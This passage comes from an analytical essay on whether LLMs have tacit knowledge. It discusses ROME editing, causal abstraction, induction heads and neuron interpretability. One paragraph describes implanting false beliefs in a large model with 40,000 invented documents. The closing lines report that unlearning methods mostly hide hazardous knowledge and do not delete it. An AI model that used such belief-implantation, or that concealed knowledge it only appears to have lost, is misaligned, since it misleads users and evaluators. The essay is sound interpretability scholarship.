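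Causal tracing also avoids adding a new fact to the model, since it restores only activations that the model produced. A useful next step would be to record the vector at "Tower" in one prompt and restore it in a noisy run of a prompt with quite different wording. If this restored the answer "Paris" across many such pairs, Budding would have evidence of a shared cause that does not depend on ROME.

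### Should the Louvre move too?

Budding's article relies on paraphrases, but the test she described to Cursor concerns the consequences of an edit. If researchers edit a model to place Paris in Italy, does it also place the Louvre there? The CounterFact tests use the Louvre in the opposite way, as an example of a neighbour that should stay in Paris when researchers change the Eiffel Tower's location.

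Edited models sometimes get the consequences of an edit right. Budding cites a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, which then generated text saying that people walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

These are single examples, and systematic tests give worse results. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested the consequences of several thousand edits, counting only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. One example is close to Budding's: if Rome is now in France, the Colosseum should be in France too. On questions of this type, which ask about another subject but depend on the edited fact,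 GPT-2 edited with ROME scored 37.7 per cent.

This does not by itself count against tacit knowledge, because the interview test requires more than tacit knowledge of a single fact. A model may well have learned directly from text that the Louvre is in France, without working it out from where Paris is.

The low score makes it doubtful that ROME replaces a fact in the form the model normally uses. Cohen and colleagues also tested leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME, averaged over all their tests. The models could evidently draw many of these inferences when the new fact was in the prompt.

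Other results in the same study bear more directly on Davies's definition, and one supports Budding. When Cohen and colleagues referred to the subject by another name, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince, the edit carried over at least 86.8 per cent of the time in every setting. This is a harder test of shared meaning than CounterFact's paraphrases, which always keep the subject's exact name. However, many of the aliases share a word with the original name.

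The most damaging result is that editing one fact about a subject can corrupt the model's answers about others. Changing who Prince's siblings are should not change who his mother is, but after ROME edits GPT-2 got only 37.6 per cent of such questions right, though it had answered them all correctly before. On edits to well-known subjects, LLaMA scored 20.6 per cent after ROME and 78.0 per cent with the "Imagine that" prompt. CounterFact misses this damage because its specificity score tests only facts about other subjects.

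The formula may explain this. ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, so the edit alters the layer's output for every prompt containing that name, whether the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower's city or its height. The shared mechanism may cover the tower as a whole, or the edit may damage separate mechanisms that lie close together. Either way, the experiment does not isolate one cause for one fact, which Budding's toy example with Paris and Berlin requires.

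Niu and colleagues also report that ROME edits do not carry over reliably between synonyms such as "toothache" and "tooth pain", which is direct evidence against a cause shared by everything with the same meaning. ROME failed their test of reversed statements too. In that test, a model edited to give Rome as Canada's capital should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. The test is a little unfair, because Rome is already the capital of Italy and nobody edited that fact. Meng and colleagues had warned that the two directions need separate edits. At best, then, the common cause covers prompts that name the subject and leave the model to supply the rest.

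Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Part of their evidence is that the methods used to edit facts also work on grammar. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron that mattered for both "this" and "that", and another that mattered for both "these" and "those". Budding could welcome this finding, since the concept of tacit knowledge was meant to describe this kind of common cause behind a grammatical rule.

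### Newer models

Budding thinks it is reasonable to assume that newer LLMs also have tacit knowledge, given how much better they perform. This argument is odd, because she holds elsewhere that performance alone cannot settle what goes on inside a model. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's scores on the consequences of an edit rose with model size. But apart from GPT-3, whose weights they could not edit, the largest model in their study had 20 billion parameters.

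Later evaluations have mostly been discouraging. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) attributes much of the reported success of editing to artificial tests, some of which check an edit with the same prompt used to make it. It also finds that editing breaks down when researchers make many edits in sequence. These problems matter more to engineers than to Budding, because she needs only one clean edit at a time and relies on a study that did test paraphrases.

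The results that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *Believe It or Not* are harder to dismiss. The researchers tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than ten times the size of GPT-J. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depend on the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, a newer method that also edits selected weights, did badly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

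Training the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, worked much better. The model's reasoning then relied on most of the false claims, and its answers defended them against another model's counterarguments. But such training can change weights throughout the network, and 40,000 documents could create many separate associations. Consistent answers after that much training are therefore weak evidence for a single inner cause.

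Even with this method, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a single internal cause had controlled everything the model said about gravity, the training should have changed its responses in both tasks.

These results weaken the argument from editing, but they don't show that large models lack common causes. Slocum and colleagues mainly tested distant consequences and resistance to argument, neither of which Davies requires for tacit knowledge. To test Budding's claim on a current model, researchers would still have to change one component and check how this affects both paraphrases of the fact and other facts about the same subject.

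## What mechanistic interpretability can and cannot reveal

A ROME edit is hard to interpret partly because nobody has a worked-out account of how GPT-J recalls a fact. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik argue that explainable AI researchers should try to develop such accounts, as cognitive scientists do for people and animals, and that some have already begun.

### Predicting a system and changing it

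Budding and Zednik start from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. As they read them, trust in an AI system requires that people be able to describe its behaviour accurately and to control it. For example, a bank that wants to avoid discrimination has to predict whether its credit-scoring system will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker whose vision system misses cyclists has to know what to change inside the system. Budding and Zednik think most existing methods help with only one of these two tasks.

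Top-down methods start from behaviour. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanation) takes one input, makes many small changes to it and records how the output responds. It then fits a simple formula to the results,

output ≈ *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where each *z* is 1 if a certain word or patch of the image is present and 0 if it is missing. A large *w* marks a feature that mattered. The formula holds only for inputs close to the original, but researchers can also train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the network's answers to all inputs.

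Such a model can predict the network's outputs well and still be wrong about how the network works. A decision tree that checks for pointy ears might identify every cat correctly while the network relies on pupils. If an engineer then changed the tree's test for ears, the network would stay the same.

Bottom-up methods start from a network's parts. Feature optimisation adjusts an artificial image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, which suggests what the unit detects. Chris Olah and colleagues found units that detect curves and groups of units that detect dogs' heads. An engineer could suppress such a unit. But the images are often hard to interpret, and a unit that responds to pointy ears may contribute nothing to the answer "cat". Even a long list of units isn't enough to predict how the whole network will respond to a new image.

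A cognitive model must reproduce the system's behaviour, and its parts must correspond to something in the hardware, so that researchers can use it to predict the system and decide where to intervene. Budding and Zednik concede that many of the best cognitive models are not easy to understand. A model that meets both requirements would therefore not by itself make an AI system transparent.

The division into two camps is a little too simple. Meng and colleagues began with one part of a network and then checked the model's behaviour on thousands of prompts, so they already did some of what Budding and Zednik ask for.

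### Induction heads

Budding and Zednik take their first example from mechanistic interpretability. It concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights. The strategy is one that the philosopher Robert Cummins called functional analysis: break a complex ability into simpler ones until each can be matched with a part of the system. One simple component of in-context learning is the pattern

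A B … A → B.

If a text has mentioned "Carlos Zednik" and the word "Carlos" comes up again, "Zednik" is a good guess for what follows.

Two attention heads in different layers can do this together. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "Zednik" records that "Carlos" came just before. When the model reaches the second "Carlos", the later head, called the induction head, gives most weight to positions that follow an earlier "Carlos". "Zednik" is in that position, so the head makes it more probable as the next token. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it can complete a pair of names that never appeared in the training data.

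This is arguably a better example of Davies's common cause than any edited fact, because one mechanism handles a whole class of inputs and nobody wrote the rule down. But the rule concerns repetition and does not cover what the repeated words mean.

Budding and Zednik overstate the evidence on induction heads when they report that researchers found them throughout a full-sized LLM and that in-context learning fell significantly when the heads were "knocked out". They credit the work to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, whose 2021 paper analysed models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Catherine Olsson and colleagues performed the knock-outs in a 2022 follow-up, on small models. For larger models with MLP layers, they offered correlational evidence, such as induction heads forming at about the same point in training as in-context learning improved. They also measured in-context learning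 broadly, by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. A model could improve on that measure without getting better at learning a new task from examples.

The causal case is good for small models and suggestive for large ones. Even for small models, it explains one component of next-word prediction, and the bank would still not know how its system treats women.

Budding and Zednik themselves warn that an ability may involve so many layers that an explanation in terms of parts becomes unreadable, that interfering with induction heads might also damage other abilities, and that nobody knows whether the approach will scale to much larger models. The interpretability team at Anthropic, where Elhage and Olsson did this work, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models through decomposition into parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey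 (2026) describes a substantial shift towards work that could help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. The reasons Lindsey gives are mostly urgent practical needs, so the shift is not an admission that decomposition has failed, but it does suggest that a complete cognitive model of a large LLM is not close.

### Adding three numbers

Causal abstraction analysis, the other example, works in the opposite direction. Researchers first guess an algorithm and then search the network for it. The guess often comes from engineering, a habit that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer called "tools-to-theories".

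In an example from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, a network adds three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. An obvious algorithm computes *S*<sub>1</sub> = *X* + *Y* and then *S*<sub>2</sub> = *S*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*. If the network works this way, some location inside it, *L*<sub>1</sub>, should hold *X* + *Y*.

To test this, researchers can run the network on two sets of numbers and copy the contents of *L*<sub>1</sub> from one run into the other. Suppose the first run is 1 + 2 + 3 and the second is 4 + 5 + 9. Putting the second run's *L*<sub>1</sub> into the first should give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If *L*<sub>1</sub> held *Y* + *Z* instead, the result would be 1 + (5 + 9) = 15, and if it held the finished sum, the result would be 18. When the network and the algorithm agree across many swaps, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

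The same test would work for the Eiffel Tower. The algorithm would be "identify the landmark, then give its city". The swap would take the representation of the Brandenburg Gate from one prompt and put it into a differently worded prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The answer should then change to "Berlin".

Geiger (2025) has extended the theory to cover causal tracing and several other methods, and to allow for algorithms that fit a network only to some degree. The second extension could help Budding, because editing scores below 100 per cent are hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing idea of a common cause. Budding and Zednik worry about scale, because although the ways to add three numbers are easy to list, too many algorithms might underlie next-word prediction to test them one by one.

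### What makes an intervention sound

Both examples depend on finding a representation inside the network and on changing it without affecting anything else. In the dissertation, Budding devotes a chapter to each problem.

For the first, Budding draws on the philosopher Rosa Cao's "representational pragmatism", which sets conditions for when a pattern of activity is an explanatory representation. Such conditions are needed because activations can carry information that the model never uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. They also distinguish the vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction in the vector space, from its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interpretability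 researchers often use "feature" for both.

The distinction matters for tacit knowledge because Davies's common cause is a vehicle. Like Davies, Budding does not require this vehicle to have content that researchers can describe, although her article calls the search for such content a promising direction.

For interventions, Budding builds on the philosopher James Woodward. Suppose researchers want to know whether an internal variable *V* causes an answer *A*. In Woodward's 2003 account, a sound intervention meets four conditions:

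- It changes *V*.
- It overrides the usual causes of *V*, so that *V* depends on the intervention alone.
- It affects *A* only by way of *V*.
- It is independent of anything else that affects *A* by another route.

Replacing one activation in a network with fixed weights meets these conditions fairly easily, because the researcher sets the value and the rest of the network runs as usual. It is harder to say what *V* is. The vector at "Tower" may encode more than the tower's city, so swapping it would show that the vector affects the output, but not that a representation of the city does.

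ROME does worse on the third condition, because an edit may override the model's existing record of where the tower stands instead of changing the answer through it.

Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes several things at once. *Surgical* interventions avoid this, but they may be impossible for a mechanism and its parts, since changing the whole also changes some of the parts. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* proposes a compromise: an intervention may change several levels as long as it is surgical within each. In a language model, this would mean changing one fact at the level of facts and a well-defined set of activations at the level below. The editing experiments did not achieve this. Budding told Cursor that one could "write an entire dissertation just on" the conditions for a truly causal intervention.

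Budding then applies the framework to two intervention-based methods from the empirical literature, which the dissertation's published summary does not name. Budding finds "convincing, albeit preliminary" evidence that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge in contemporary LLMs. This conclusion is about as cautious as the one in the 2025 article, even though Budding now has explicit criteria to judge by.

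### When several explanations pass the same test

Budding also uses interventions to answer Quine, who doubted that anyone could identify the one set of rules that guides a speaker. Interventions do rule out many candidate sets of rules, but with an unlimited version of causal abstraction, the same problem would arise for the network's internals.

Suppose a network has separately memorised each of the 100 prompts about the four landmarks, with the same 25 wordings for each landmark. Before it looks up the answer, the network must represent which prompt it has received. A researcher can translate that representation into a pair, (landmark, wording). If the researcher changes "Eiffel Tower" to "Brandenburg Gate" in the pair, keeps the wording and translates the pair back, the network moves to another entry in its table and answers "Berlin". The algorithm "identify the landmark, then give its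 city" passes every test, even though the network has only a table and the landmark exists only in the researcher's translation.

In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They even obtained a perfect match with language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task.

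The natural reply is to limit the translation. Distributed alignment search, for instance, allows only rotations of the vector space. Laird (2024) presents it as a way to assess which of many candidate algorithms matches a network. Testing the translation on prompts that were not used to find it also helps. If the memorising network gives its 100 prompts arbitrary codes, a translation worked out from 80 of them will not work for the other 20. I don't think this is a complete answer, because the limit to rotations assumes that networks represent things in a simple linear way, which is an empirical claim.

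Mechanistic interpretability doesn't always identify a single explanation of a network's behaviour. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could match the same network. They also considered the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it supports prediction and control.

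Those are Budding and Zednik's two demands, so their case for cognitive models survives. An engineer with two explanations that both predict the system and show where to change it has no urgent reason to choose between them. The claim about tacit knowledge is harder to defend this way, because Davies asks whether a common cause exists. If one successful explanation contains such a cause and another does not, their usefulness will not settle whether it exists.

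Williams and colleagues question whether a model's representations have one true decomposition. Researchers can break these representations into features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, but the features are coarser or finer depending on the experimenter's settings. Many researchers treat this as a defect, while Williams and colleagues compare it with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither has the only correct description.

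Pluralism about levels fits Davies's account, because he always defines systematicity relative to a pattern. A model could have one mechanism for sights in Paris and, within it, a separate one for the Eiffel Tower. But pluralism does not reconcile rival explanations at the same level. A network that first adds *X* and *Y* works differently from one that first adds *Y* and *Z*, even if both always give the correct sum.

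More behavioural evidence may help here. Williams and colleagues, citing Budding and Zednik, argue that behaviour can suggest and constrain hypotheses about mechanisms. They recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown as well as success rates. Two explanations that make the same predictions for ordinary prompts may predict different mistakes on a less ordinary one, such as "The tower built for the 1889 World's Fair stands in".

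### Do neurons have one job?

Budding also worries that an intervention on one fact may disturb others, because each unit helps represent many things. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and the leading explanation has been superposition. A space with *n* dimensions can contain only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. By using these directions, a network can represent more things than it has neurons, but each neuron then helps represent many of them.

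In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its main evidence for this. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share.

In the essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also discusses the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related ones. Many apparent extra functions developed from the original one. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't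 contain "iy".

Cammarata admits that some people would count that as one job and others as two. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked with Geiger on causal abstraction, considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

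Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran some of the missing experiments in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Another model used short written descriptions of neurons to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

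A model can be hard to understand even when its individual neurons are readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The connections between parts are a separate problem. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that even with a perfect list of features, there would still be large weights between features that never interact in practice.

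Shone and Dunlap (2026) report the results closest to Budding's question in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But the same neuron can still contribute to answers on unrelated topics in different prompts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is readable, but Budding's worry about side effects remains because switching the neuron off could affect both answers.

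Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits Budding's suggestion that a common cause may be spread across a network, but it does not show that the cause is common, because the model could use a different set of relevant neurons for each wording of a prompt.

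Neurons already look useful for controlling models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to steer models' behaviour about as well as methods that require training. They also examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most appear to hide it instead. An engineer who tested only the model's answers could easily mistake hidden knowledge for deleted knowledge.
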